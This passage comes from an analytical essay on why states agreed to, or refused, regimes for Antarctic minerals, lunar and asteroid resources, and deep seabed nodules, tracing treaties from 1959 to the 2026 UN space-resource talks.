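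The Cold War made those costs larger. Beck argues that each bloc cared more about denying Antarctica to the other than about using it. He adds that the treaty was signed about five months before the U-2 affair, when the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane and relations soured. If the twelve states had a limited time to agree, the reason may have been that relations between the superpowers were briefly good, rather than that someone was about to find out what Antarctica was worth.

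Scientific cooperation also mattered, though it is hard to separate from strategy. The Geophysical Year gave twelve governments a working arrangement that their scientists wanted to keep. In July 1959 a State Department official described science as "the shield behind which these activities are carried out". Scientific cooperation probably does more to explain which governments negotiated the treaty and why they trusted one another's stations than why they wanted soldiers kept out.

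Article IV preserved the claimants' claims without the expense of defending them. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it naive to expect claimants to accept this compromise for long if they came to believe that they could make their claims good without too much sacrifice. This is a version of the unravelling argument in which the compromise fails because a claimant becomes able to win, which could happen without any discovery.

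The 1959 treaty gives little support to the idea that an agreement requires uncertainty over who will benefit, because the United States was visibly in the lead and signed anyway. But the treaty does not refute the idea either, because that would require a leader that gave up something of value. The United States kept its basis for a territorial claim, its access to the whole continent and its influence over decisions. It did give up the chance to strengthen its legal position through further exploration, but it had already decided not to press a claim.

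### From company inquiries to the decision of 1981

By 1969 companies interested in prospecting for minerals had sent at least three inquiries to consultative governments. Any answer would have provoked a quarrel. States that rejected a territorial claim would object if the claimant issued a permit, and the claimant would object if a non-claimant issued one for the same area.

The consultative parties put minerals on the agenda of their 1972 meeting and agreed to return to the subject in 1975. Expectations rose sharply in between. The drilling ship Glomar Challenger found traces of natural gas near Antarctica, the price of oil jumped in 1973, and the Soviet Union set up a base near the Dufek Massif to prospect for minerals. The press published the US Geological Survey's very rough estimate of Antarctic oil and gas. In early 1975, Texas Geophysical Instruments unsuccessfully asked the State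 Department for a permit to prospect in the Ross and Weddell Seas.

Almost none of this was known to be true. The Office of Technology Assessment later judged that the gas traces probably had no significance for petroleum, and that the Geological Survey's estimate, since discredited, had rested on virtually no data. Governments changed their view of how much might be there in the 1970s, but they remained nearly as uncertain about it as before.

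At a special meeting in Paris in 1976, the parties differed on many points about how to handle minerals but agreed to an informal moratorium on exploration and exploitation. In 1977 they formally urged voluntary restraint while they worked towards a minerals regime. In Buenos Aires in 1981 they resolved to conclude one "as a matter of urgency".

The parties reached an agreement on fish and krill before minerals, though. Fleets were already catching both in Antarctic waters, some stocks were depleted, and the parties expected the catch to grow. They adopted a convention on marine living resources in 1980, and it entered into force in 1982. Many of them had considered this a far easier subject than minerals, even though fishing was under way and the countries that owned the fleets were known. This episode fits well with a common interest in not destroying the stocks, but it does not fit the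 argument that agreement requires a resource to be out of reach.

The parties expected a major mineral discovery to make agreement harder. They also feared that if a discovery came before there were rules, a company might go ahead under its own country's laws or those of a claimant. *Summary, Issues, and Options* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1989) describes the danger as an unregulated "gold rush" that could unravel the whole treaty system.

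The reasoning makes sense because a deposit has a location. If a foreign company found a large oilfield off the coast that Australia claims, Australia would gain a great deal from insisting on its sovereignty, and the company's home country would gain from denying it. Norway, with no discovery in its own sector, would have no similar stake in the find. Before the discovery, no claimant could tell whether its own sector held the oil. Uncertainty about the value of the deposits and uncertainty about who would benefit therefore largely coincide here, and a single find could end both.

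The parties did not know how much the rights would be worth, but every claimant already knew that it would benefit from strong rights for claimants, and every non-claimant knew that it would benefit from open access. This knowledge may be why the negotiation still took six years. The parties believed that a major discovery would have ruined the talks, but nobody has made one, so that belief remains untested.

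### How the 1988 convention divided control

The parties adopted the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities on 2 June 1988. According to *The Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1989), they intended neither to promote nor to prohibit mining. They repeated the substance of Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty in the convention, so that a mine could open without any party giving up its position on who owned the land.

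Companies would have needed a sponsoring state at every stage. They could have prospected without prior authorization. Going further would have required a state to propose opening a particular area, with a detailed assessment of the environmental effects, and a commission of the consultative parties to agree by consensus. A separate agreement on liability for damage would also have had to be in force.

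A regulatory committee would then take over the area. Under Article 29 of the convention, it would normally have ten members. Four would be claimants, including any state that claimed the area, and six non-claimants, including the United States and the Soviet Union. Approving an exploration plan would require a two-thirds majority that also contained a majority of each group. If all ten voted, two claimants or three non-claimants could block the plan.

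This arrangement kept either side from outvoting the other and would have stopped a technological leader from acting alone. Although the parties had hurried to agree before a discovery, they left much of the hardest bargaining, over who would get the money, until after one. The commission was to work out the levies on operators later, and because every member had a veto over opening an area, each could have demanded concessions once prospectors had reported a promising field.

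### Why Australia and France refused

To enter into force, the convention needed ratification by sixteen of the twenty consultative parties that had adopted it, including all seven claimants, the United States and the Soviet Union. Any of those nine states could therefore block it. Australia announced in May 1989 that it would not sign, and France soon did the same. Both called instead for full environmental protection of the continent.

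Public opinion had moved quickly. In January 1989 an Argentine supply ship, the Bahía Paraíso, ran aground off the Antarctic Peninsula and leaked fuel, and in March the Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska. Environmental groups had opposed the convention from the start because they thought legal certainty would encourage companies to mine, and the oceanographer Jacques Cousteau campaigned against it in France.

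Paul Keating, then Australia's treasurer, objected for a different reason. He was concerned that Australia might lose revenue and sovereign rights in the territory it claimed. A claimant with these concerns can see a ban as better than regulated mining, because a ban leaves both the oil and the claim in place. If other countries' companies mined the area under an international committee, the oil would be gone and the claimant might receive little in return.

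The Strategist's *The Moon's Artemis Accords are no blueprint for mining Antarctica* blames the United Nations, whose General Assembly called in 1986 for a moratorium on the talks until all countries could take part. The timing does not fit well, because the consultative parties carried on and finished the text eighteen months later. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that United Nations pressure had, if anything, spurred them to finish, because they wanted to keep control of the matter. They had also resisted outside involvement in the early 1970s, when several developing countries tried to bring Antarctica into the law of the sea negotiations. Those countries wanted it declared, like the deep seabed, the common heritage of mankind, which no state may own and which is to be managed for the benefit of all.

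No discovery preceded the refusals, and no new technological leader had emerged. When the convention failed, its parties knew roughly as little about Antarctica's minerals as they had in 1981. Uncertainty was therefore not enough to secure agreement, and a loss of uncertainty does not explain why a text that governments had spent six years negotiating came to nothing within a year.

### The 1991 ban

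In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the parties could have negotiated a fundamentally different compromise, and reported that few of them would consider a complete ban. In October 1991 the parties agreed to a ban when they signed the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty in Madrid. The Protocol prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research, and entered into force in January 1998.

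Environmental politics explains why the parties turned to a ban, but states with mining and oil companies probably accepted it so quickly because they expected Antarctic minerals to be worth little. *Summary, Issues, and Options* estimated that any oilfield or metal mine was about three decades away, if one ever came, and that only a deposit of world-class size and quality would be profitable. Oil had also become much cheaper since the early 1980s.

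Insurance is a weaker explanation for the mining ban. A state that wants insurance against others profiting more from mining should want a guaranteed share of the proceeds, and the protocol gives nobody a share. It does prevent rivals from getting rich by mining in Antarctica, but only by banning mining for everyone. The United States, whose companies were among the most likely to profit, delayed its agreement in mid-1991 until the others accepted a clearer way out of the ban. A government sure it would never want to mine would have had little reason to insist on this.

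### What can happen in 2048

The ban has no expiry date, though people often say it expires in 2048, repeating the earlier mistake about 1991. Under Article 25 of the protocol, the consultative parties can change the ban at any time if all of them agree. From January 2048, fifty years after the protocol entered into force, any one of them can also demand a review conference, but the ban continues if none does.

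Lifting the ban at such a conference would take several steps:

| Step | What the protocol requires |
|---|---|
| Proposal | It must include a binding legal regime for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what conditions |
| Adoption | A majority of all parties, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991 |
| Entry into force | Ratification by three-quarters of the consultative parties, including all 26 |
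| Exit | If the change is not in force three years after its adoption, any party may give notice and leave two years later |

Each of the 26 can therefore block a change, and they include the United States, Russia, China and all seven claimants. The exit clause is the weak point, but a state that wanted to mine could not use it alone. At least 20 of the 26 would first have to vote for an amendment that then failed to enter into force. Even if they adopted it in 2048, no state could leave by this route before 2053, and Article IV of the treaty would still bind a state that left the protocol.

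The 2048 date may still matter because governments expect it to. The Lowy Institute notes a continuing debate over whether China or another party will ask for a conference, and compares 2048 with 1991, which the treaty system survived. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because in 1991 the parties had just agreed on a stronger regime and nobody had found any resources to fight over.

### Russian surveys and the ban in 2026

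The ban remains in force in 2026. The main doubts about it concern Russia, whose ships have carried out seismic surveys in Antarctic waters for many years. In 2024 British members of parliament heard evidence about the surveys, and newspapers reported that Russia had found about 511 billion barrels of oil, partly in waters off the sector that Britain, Argentina and Chile all claim. The British government told parliament that Russia had repeatedly given assurances that its surveys were scientific.

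A seismic survey records sound waves reflected by layers of rock under the seabed. It can reveal thick sediments and structures in which oil might collect, but only drilling can establish that there is oil. A figure in barrels derived from such data is an estimate of what might exist, not of what a company could extract at a profit. The American estimate that the press published in the 1970s had the same weakness.

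The surveys also do not prove a breach of the protocol. Scientists studying how the continents separated use the same method as an oil company looking for a prospect, and the ban exempts research. If the surveys are a case of unravelling by reinterpretation, this makes them a good example. Russia affirms the rule and calls its work science, so a test that looks for open denial would detect nothing. Drilling for oil, a licence for a company or a refusal to share the data would be stronger evidence of a breach.

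The surveys could matter even if they are lawful, because the knowledge gained from them need not be shared equally. If Russia learned enough to expect a large field in a particular place, it would enter a review conference knowing more than the other parties about what it was giving up under the ban. It would still need at least nineteen of the other 25 states to vote with it.

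## Outer space: the 1967 treaty, the Moon Agreement and mining rights

In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that no state could claim territory beyond Earth, eight years after twelve governments signed a treaty freezing territorial claims in Antarctica. The Outer Space Treaty now has 118 parties, according to *The Outer Space Treaty Won’t Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026). In 1979 the UN General Assembly adopted the Moon Agreement, on sharing the Moon's resources, but none of the leading space powers joined it. Nobody could mine the Moon in 1967 or 1979, so infeasibility alone cannot explain why they accepted the first agreement and not the second.

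### What the treaty forbids and what it leaves open

Article I of the 1967 treaty leaves outer space free for every state to explore and use. Article II bars states from appropriating any of it by a claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation" or in any other way. A state therefore cannot acquire a crater by planting a flag or building a base there.

Article IV bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit and on celestial bodies. It also restricts the Moon to peaceful purposes, which rules out military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, according to the treaty history in Defense Daily. The article does not cover conventional weapons in orbit, or a nuclear missile that crosses space on the way to a target on Earth. In November 1967, less than a month after the treaty entered into force, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union was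 probably developing a weapon that would travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit. He did not accuse Moscow of a breach, because the warhead would come down before completing a full orbit.

The treaty has no rule on who owns extracted material. Supporters of mining compare lunar ice to fish on the high seas, which belong to whoever catches them although nobody owns the sea. Opponents reply that digging out a deposit and selling it appropriates part of the Moon, and that a state with no title to the Moon cannot give a company title to a piece of it.

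Early practice slightly favours the supporters. Apollo crews brought home about 380 kilograms of rock and soil, Soviet robots brought back about 300 grams, and each government treated the material as its own. Other governments accepted this, but the samples were scientific, and the treaty explicitly protects scientific investigation. They may not accept a company emptying a deposit for profit.

### Insurance or fear of a contest in 1966

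In 1966 neither the American nor the Soviet government could be sure that it would be the first to land people on the Moon. The Soviet probe Luna 9 made the first soft landing in February, and the American Surveyor 1 followed on 2 June. Two weeks later both governments submitted draft treaties to the United Nations. In intelligence estimates from the period, since declassified, American analysts thought the Soviet Union probably would not match Apollo's timetable, but they did not rule it out. The Soviet leadership had secretly committed itself in 1964 to a crewed landing, so it presumably thought it had a chance.

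The outcome still looked open while governments were ratifying the treaty. On 27 January 1967, the day it opened for signature, three American astronauts died in a fire during a launch rehearsal. On 24 April the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when his spacecraft crashed on its return to Earth, and the US Senate unanimously approved the treaty the next day.

The Moon's economic value was unknown because nobody had yet obtained a sample of it. The US Army had designed a lunar outpost in 1959, but the government never built it. Both powers were spending heavily to win the prestige of arriving first. The treaty left all of that prestige to the winner, so both could sign it and continue the race.

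Each power gave up the chance to turn a landing into a territorial claim, and in return it no longer had to worry that its rival would do so. This was a form of insurance, and in 1966 either power might have needed it. When President Johnson proposed the treaty that May, he thought the time was right and wanted no delay. His haste is consistent with the idea that the two powers had to agree before one of them landed.

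Fear of a damaging contest also fits these facts, and it explains more of the treaty. Nuclear weapons in orbit would have endangered both the United States and the Soviet Union whichever reached the Moon first, so both stood to gain from banning them. Both had seen what a nuclear explosion could do in space when an American test, Starfish Prime, damaged several satellites in 1962.

The Soviet Union had also accepted the main rules while it appeared to be ahead. The General Assembly's declaration of legal principles for space dates from 13 December 1963, according to UNOOSA, the UN office for space affairs. Both powers supported the declaration, which already ruled out national appropriation. By then the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, the first man and the first woman into space. The declaration was a smaller commitment than a treaty, but the Soviet Union accepted it without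 holding out for the right to claim territory.

American astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, ending the uncertainty over who would get there first. If the United States had given up territorial claims only to guard against another country winning that race, the reason no longer applied. It still kept to the rule, and in a law passed that November, Congress described the American flag on the Moon as a symbolic gesture and not a claim of sovereignty. Any party may leave the treaty on a year's notice, and none has done so.

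This wasn't a severe test, because a claim to the Moon would have gained the United States nothing and caused a serious quarrel. Fear of a costly contest is still the better explanation, since it accounts for both the nuclear ban and American behaviour after the landing. Uncertainty about the winner was real in 1966 and may have made signing easier, but there is little sign that the treaty depended on it.

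### Why the space powers stayed out of the Moon Agreement

The 1979 Moon Agreement declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind, an idea its drafters borrowed from the negotiations then under way on the deep seabed. Nobody may own those resources while they are in the ground. Under Article 11, the parties promise to set up an international regime to govern exploitation when it "is about to become feasible". One purpose of the regime is to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that have contributed to exploring the Moon.

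The infeasibility of lunar mining was not enough to secure wide acceptance of the Moon Agreement. The last Apollo crew had returned in 1972, the United States had retired the rocket that carried them, and lunar samples had revealed no ore worth the cost of fetching it. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union signed the agreement, and France and India signed but did not ratify it. It entered into force in 1984 with five ratifications and had seventeen parties after Saudi Arabia withdrew in January 2024.

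Part of the opposition in the United States came from the L5 Society, a group that hoped to settle space and lobbied the Senate against the agreement. Its members feared that countries without rockets would outvote the United States in the future regime and that no company would invest under such rules. Soviet negotiators had long resisted the common heritage principle. The United States was also still negotiating over the seabed, and other governments could have cited a concession on the Moon as a precedent in those talks.

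None of these objections depended on when mining would start. The agreement left open how the regime would vote, what a mining company would pay and who would receive the money. It put off the hardest bargaining until exploitation was close, when the parties would be most likely to know who stood to gain. A state that signed in 1979 would have accepted the principle of sharing without knowing the terms. The Antarctic minerals convention later also left its levies open.

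The space powers couldn't predict which company would mine the Moon, or in which decade, but they could predict that rules written to benefit countries without rockets would require them to give up more than anyone else. The concession mattered even though mining was far off, because the rules were meant to last. In Fearon's model, states have more reason to hold out for better terms when the rules will last longer.

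The United States and the Soviet Union also had little to gain from the Moon Agreement. The 1967 treaty already protected each of them from the other's territorial claims and from nuclear weapons in orbit, so the new agreement would mostly have added a duty to share.

The Moon Agreement is therefore good evidence that states may not agree to share a resource even when mining it is infeasible and its value is unknown. It is compatible with the claim that such agreements require uncertainty about who will benefit, because the spacefaring states that stayed out had a fair idea that they would be among the winners. But most countries without a space programme stayed out too, although the agreement was written largely for their benefit. They may have seen little point in rules on sharing that bound no country capable of mining.

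### From common heritage to national mining laws

In 2015 the US Congress passed a law that, according to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, explicitly provides for the property rights of American citizens and companies in space resources. The law applies to material they have already extracted, and Congress added that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later adopted similar laws. Space4Peace's *Moon mining is getting closer to reality* notes that most such laws declare mining lawful and leave the details to future regulations.

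A technological leader that expects to win a contest has an obvious reason to pass a law like this. Luxembourg is not one, but it wanted to attract foreign space companies. The Emirates extend their guarantee to any company with its headquarters or a subsidiary there. A small state can profit from mining rights without knowing who will win, as long as the winner is registered in its territory.

In 2020 the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon and other bodies. The signatories affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. They also provide for safety zones around sites, where states notify one another of their operations and coordinate to avoid interference. The Accords do not require anyone to share profits. They apply only to governments' civil activities, as SpacePolicyOnline's *Serbia,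 Mauritius Bring Artemis Accords to 70* notes, so they do not bind companies or armed forces.

The Accords have spread much faster than the Moon Agreement did. Vietnam became the 78th signatory in late October 2026, according to MeteoWeb's *Spazio* (2026). When Malta became the 65th in May, Tech Times' *Artemis Accords Update* (2026) listed all the signatories, including at least eleven of the seventeen parties to the Moon Agreement. The list did not include China or Russia, which are planning a joint research station on the Moon with their own partners.

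A country can belong to both the Moon Agreement and the Accords without contradiction, since it can hold that extraction is lawful and still want an international regime to govern it. Saudi Arabia, however, signed the Accords and within six months gave notice that it was leaving the Moon Agreement. This is a case of unravelling by withdrawal, although no discovery had been made and Saudi Arabia was not ahead in space.

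### What the UN talks have and have not agreed

A working group of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) is trying to draft recommended principles for all the committee's members. Its mandate, set out in UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, is to finish them in 2027. The committee would then have to approve them by consensus, and the General Assembly might adopt them.

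The group's chair and vice-chair separated the easy clauses from the disputed ones in July 2025. In Freeland and Ahmed (2025), in *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, the first part contains ideas on which the members seemed broadly to agree, though much of the wording was still open. The second part contains ideas on which they did not:

| Subject | Broad agreement in July 2025 | No common understanding |
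|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Mining must not amount to national appropriation | Extraction is not inherently appropriation |
| Safety | States conduct mining safely and help people in distress | A state may declare a temporary safety zone around its site |
| Environment | States restore mined areas as far as practicable | States avoid depleting the resources of an area |
| Benefits | Mining is for the benefit of all humankind | Future rules may divide the benefits, or set aside a portion of the material for other states and scientists |
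| Oversight | Each state authorizes and supervises its own companies | A future international mechanism may license and monitor mining |

The clauses in the middle column mostly restate the 1967 treaty or apply it to mining. Those in the right column would determine who gains. For example, requiring companies to leave part of every deposit in place would benefit the second to arrive at the expense of the first.

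The dispute over extraction continued in later drafts. *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), a response from the observer organization Space Renaissance International, shows that the October 2025 version still listed the clause among those without a common understanding. Another draft followed that December. In April 2026 the chair promised a consolidated version by early September and up to six further meetings, with the goal of reaching consensus in 2027, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. The group scheduled the first meeting for 24 September.

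Consensus on the principles looks difficult. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, describes a June session at which the full committee could not agree on its own report, which left it without an agreed agenda or schedule for 2027. One of the disputes was over the term "developing countries", which the United States rejected and China and several others insisted on keeping. Any of the committee's 110 members can block a decision, so it tends to dilute what it adopts. Even if adopted, the principles would be recommendations, which a state could disregard without breaking a treaty.

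Rivalry over the Moon has not stopped governments from agreeing on narrower matters. In November 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, which manages radio frequencies, adopted a proposal by China, Russia and Brazil for a resolution on communications for lunar missions. Global Times' *ITU adopts first-ever resolution on spectrum use for lunar exploration* (2026) reports that ten countries have filed for frequencies on or around the Moon. Two missions that transmit on the same frequency in the same place can interfere with each other, so even the most advanced country benefits from coordination. The resolution calls mainly for technical studies and does not divide anything valuable.

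### Gap-filling so far, with a risk of reinterpretation

By the tests of Levy and colleagues, the 1967 treaty regime is still working despite the extraction laws, because governments on both sides of the dispute appeal to the treaty. The United States and its partners have stayed in it, affirm its ban on appropriation and present their laws as consistent with it. NSS (2025) reports that some other governments argued at the UN committee's 2025 session that such laws are incompatible with Article II.

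Reinterpretation is a more serious charge, because those tests can miss it. The 1967 treaty does not forbid the sale of extracted material, so the new laws did not reverse a prohibition. The Moon Agreement's drafters thought new rules on resources were necessary twelve years later, which suggests that they did not consider the matter settled. The laws are best described as filling a gap over who owns extracted material, though the states that passed them chose the answer that suits them.

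Safety zones could go further. The lunar ice that companies hope to use lies mainly in permanently shadowed craters near the poles, and few nearby ridges have almost constant sunlight for power. If a state keeps a zone around the best of these sites for decades, it has something close to possession "by means of use or occupation". Barentine and Venkatesan expect the first nations to arrive to take the best locations and later ones to have to work around them. Brief zones that other states can enter after consultation would be much easier to reconcile with Article II. Which kind operators will want is still unknown, because nobody has built a mine yet.

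The timetable is getting shorter. A US presidential order of December 2025 set 2028 as the target for returning astronauts to the Moon, and China aims to land its own before 2030. iXBT's *Учёные призвали ввести мораторий на промышленную добычу ресурсов на Луне* (2026) reports that both countries hope to have permanent settlements there by the end of the next decade. It also reports a proposal by Florian Rabitz and Xiao-Shan Yap for a moratorium on industrial exploitation of the Moon until governments have agreed on limits. This would be a freezing regime, adopted while governments would still lose little production. The Moon Agreement shows why that may not be enough, since governments judge such a rule by what they would have to give up later.

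### Whether states are still behind the veil

Douglas Ligor and Luke Matthews are more hopeful in RAND's *Outer Space and the Veil of Ignorance* (2022), where they argue that the diplomats of the 1960s wrote good rules because they did not know how the rules would apply to them. For instance, the 1967 treaty forbids harmful contamination of other worlds, although nobody then knew of a habitable one. In 2017 NASA destroyed its Cassini probe to avoid contaminating Enceladus, a moon of Saturn with an ocean under its ice. Ligor and Matthews suggest that if a probe had already been heading for Enceladus in 1966, its owner would have wanted a weaker rule.

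They believe that states are in a similar position today on asteroid mining. Few near-Earth asteroids contain valuable minerals, so there will be few winners, and nobody knows who they will be. They propose that states agree now to share the profits that remain after those who explore and extract have recovered their costs. Developing countries would get a stake, and the countries able to mine would get limited rights to a site, predictable costs and protection from a resource race. They warn that once a company has set up its operation on an asteroid, it will have too much to lose to accept fair terms.

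They call this condition Rawls's veil of ignorance, but it is really the veil of uncertainty, since every government knows what rockets it has. Countries' space capabilities are very unequal. According to Barentine and Venkatesan, the United States made more than half of all launches to low Earth orbit in 2025 and operates a clear majority of the active satellites and other payloads. Only five countries have landed anything intact on the Moon.

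A government that leads in launches still cannot be certain that it will lead in mining. Barentine and Venkatesan also judge that China is ahead in the return to the Moon, despite the American lead in orbit. Japan was the first country to bring back material from an asteroid. A mining company would also need to find a good deposit and extract it with machines that nobody has tested at scale. This uncertainty could shrink if, for example, AI-driven industrial growth in space gave one country a much larger lead.

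So the veil is fairly thick between the United States and China and thin between those two and most other countries. An invented example shows why this matters for profit sharing. Suppose asteroid mining will yield 100 units, one country will take them all, and governments value every unit equally. The United States has a 60 per cent chance of winning, China has 35 per cent and all other countries together have 5 per cent. The United States therefore expects 60 units from competing and China expects 35, which makes 95 together. A treaty that gave 30 units to the other countries would leave the two leaders with 70, too few to give each of them as much as it expects from competing.

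They would accept only if the contest wasted more than about 26 per cent of the yield. If the others received 5 units, the leaders could accept even if they expected no contest and no waste, because the remaining 95 units would match their expectations. Uncertainty over which leader will win does not help the other countries, since neither leader expects to be in their position. Fear of losing could make the leaders somewhat more generous, but not by much if the yield is small compared with their domestic economies. Ligor and Matthews do not propose a percentage, although their plan's prospects depend heavily on it.

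They expect governments to refuse to pay for cleaning up space debris in proportion to what each has already produced, but think governments might accept charges based on future debris, because nobody knows who will produce the most. That uncertainty is doubtful for routine launches. They report that in 2022 SpaceX already had licences for 12,000 more satellites and China planned nearly 13,000, so the American and Chinese governments could both expect large bills. The uncertainty is greater for accidents and weapons tests. A single Chinese missile test in 2007 created more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track, far more than an ordinary launch leaves behind.

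Governments have another reason to agree about debris. Ligor and Matthews estimate that an operator with 50 satellites could receive up to 300 warnings of close approaches a week, or about 29,000 a week across the 4,852 satellites then active. The country with the most satellites receives the most warnings and has the most to lose from collisions. The United States would probably pay a large part of any charge on new debris, but it would also get a large part of the benefit, and it can know both before it signs.

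## The deep seabed: how changing estimates of value changed the bargain

Governments began negotiating over the seabed beyond national jurisdiction in 1967 and still have not finished the rules for mining it. The Moon Agreement took its common heritage principle from these negotiations. Expectations of what the seabed would yield were very high at first, fell in the 1980s and recovered in the 2010s. These changes make it possible to check whether states agreed more readily when they thought there was less to gain.

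### Mero's nodules and the declaration of 1970

The resource consists mainly of polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. They lie loose on the ocean floor, four to six kilometres down. In *The Mineral Resources of the Sea* (1965), the American mining engineer John Mero estimated that the Pacific alone held about 1.5 trillion tons of nodules, and argued that companies could soon mine them at a profit.

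Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, repeated Mero's figures in a speech there in November 1967. He said the nickel in the nodules would last 150,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, compared with 100 years for known reserves on land. He feared that the few countries with the technology would take the seabed for themselves, and proposed an international agency to manage it for everyone. He thought the agency could earn $6 billion a year by 1975.

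Mero had extrapolated from a few samples, so governments were bargaining over a value they believed was enormous but that nobody had verified.

On 17 December 1970 the UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. In it, governments called the seabed and its resources the common heritage of mankind, ruled out appropriation by any state or person, and promised a treaty under which states would share the benefits equitably. They left open who would license mines, what miners would pay and even where the international area began.

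The United States voted for the declaration, although its companies were among the most likely to mine the seabed. In May 1970 President Nixon had proposed that all states give up their claims to seabed resources beyond a depth of 200 metres, and that part of the royalties go to developing countries. His government wanted to stop coastal states from extending their claims over waters that its navy used, a reason that had little to do with nodules.

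The same government had opposed a freeze on seabed exploitation. In December 1969 the General Assembly called on states not to exploit the seabed until they had agreed on a regime for it. The resolution passed by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions, and most industrialized countries did not support it. In 1970 states agreed on a principle despite high estimates of the seabed's value, but it committed nobody to pay a particular amount.

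### Who could foresee gains and losses by 1975

When the conference that wrote the Law of the Sea Convention opened in 1973, most delegations could already tell how seabed mining would affect their countries. Bräuninger and König (2000), in *Making Rules for Governing Global Commons*, used economic and technological data for 1974–75 to identify 20 potential seabed miners, 21 major consumers of the metals and 22 major producers on land. New supply from the seabed would lower prices, which would help consumers and hurt producers on land. Another 89 developing countries belonged to none of these groups and could gain only from fees and redistribution.

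Twelve states had mixed interests because, by the same classification, they were both potential seabed miners and major producers on land. Canada, for example, was a leading nickel exporter, and a Canadian company belonged to one of the consortia preparing to mine the seabed. Canada's delegation pressed for limits on seabed production, as did developing countries that exported copper and cobalt.

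The positions of the 149 participating states followed these interests fairly closely. Only one wanted to keep the existing rule that anyone could take nodules, while 107 wanted a new international organization to control access completely. The strongest protection for producers on land had the support of 116. The highly industrialized Western countries and the Soviet Union preferred light regulation, but they wanted some rules because a company that invests heavily in a mine needs secure rights to its site.

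Where a delegation had not spoken on a subject, researchers estimated its position partly from its country's geography and economy. This weakens the evidence, because the estimates themselves create some of the match between interests and positions.

Bräuninger and König's scale shows how a state could want new rules but prefer having none to accepting those on offer. They score positions on access from 1, open to anyone, to 10, under full international control, and assume that a state's satisfaction falls steadily with distance from its preferred score. A state that preferred a score of 4 would value open access at 0.67 and full control at 0.33. It would prefer any rules between 1 and 7 to open access, but the rules that most states wanted would leave it worse off.

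Bräuninger and König also assume that no state knew which coalitions would win future votes in the new organization. This is the kind of veil of uncertainty Buchanan and Tullock described, but the industrialized minority had little reason to feel reassured by it. When most states want nearly the same thing, a state with the opposite preference can expect to lose whichever majority forms. Under every majority rule that Bräuninger and König tested, between 13 and 15 states could expect to lose on balance. Of the 15, eleven voted against the Convention or abstained in 1982, while 124 of the 134 states with an expected gain in the model voted in favour.

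### How Part XI divided the seabed

Part XI of the 1982 Convention, which covers the deep seabed, created the International Seabed Authority to license and supervise mining. The Authority was to have its own mining company, the Enterprise, which would operate alongside private and state-owned companies. Under this parallel system, a company that applied to mine had to survey an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority would then choose one part for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the applicant would get the other.

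The rule works the way two children can share a cake fairly, with one cutting and the other choosing. The applicant knows far more about the nodules than the Authority does, but it gains nothing by making one part worse because it does not know which part it will keep. The rule itself creates this uncertainty about who will get what, so a better survey does not remove it.

However, the rule divides only the site, and half a nodule field is worth little to an organization without ships, machines or money. The negotiators therefore added provisions to make the Enterprise a real competitor. A contractor had to sell it the necessary mining technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy that technology on the open market, and member states had to help finance its first mine.

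A production ceiling protected the mines on land. For up to 25 years, all seabed mines together could supply no more nickel than the growth in world consumption over the five years before mining began, plus 60 per cent of the growth after that. A country that expected to mine could see that it would bear most of the burden of these clauses.

### The American refusal

In April 1982 the conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and in July President Reagan announced that he would not sign. His government objected to the compulsory sale of technology, the production ceiling and its small say in the Authority's decisions. It also objected to a review clause that could eventually bind the United States to amendments it had rejected.

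One explanation is that the United States had a technological lead. American companies had invested in several of the mining consortia, and in 1978 one consortium raised hundreds of tons of nodules from a depth of about five kilometres. In 1980 Congress passed a law allowing American companies to mine in international waters while the negotiations continued. The United States could therefore expect to mine without a treaty.

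But the United States already had its lead in 1976, when Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, endorsed the parallel system and offered to help finance the Enterprise. The Carter administration kept negotiating, and by 1980 delegates had agreed on most of the text. The main change after that was a new American government that distrusted international control of business. By 1982 a recession had also cut metal prices and worsened the outlook for mining, so a rising estimate of value cannot explain the refusal.

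Other industrialized countries with mining interests, including Britain and West Germany, also refused to sign. They may have shared Reagan's economic views, but Bräuninger and König's results suggest that Part XI would have put them at a disadvantage regardless. Their interests had been clear since the mid-1970s, and the change of government in Washington probably affected how long the United States kept looking for a compromise.

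### What governments changed in 1994

The Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, signalled in 1989 that it would reopen Part XI. Informal talks began the next year and led to the Implementation Agreement of July 1994, which the General Assembly adopted by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. It kept the principle of common heritage, the Authority and the paired sites, but removed or weakened most of what the industrialized countries had opposed:

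| Subject | Part XI in 1982 | After the 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Contractors had to sell it to the Enterprise if it could not buy it elsewhere | No compulsory sale |
| Production | Ceiling tied to growth in nickel consumption | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies |
| The Enterprise | Members had to help finance its first mine | Members need not pay, and it must start with joint ventures |
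| Fees | $1 million a year from the start of a contract | No annual fee before commercial production |
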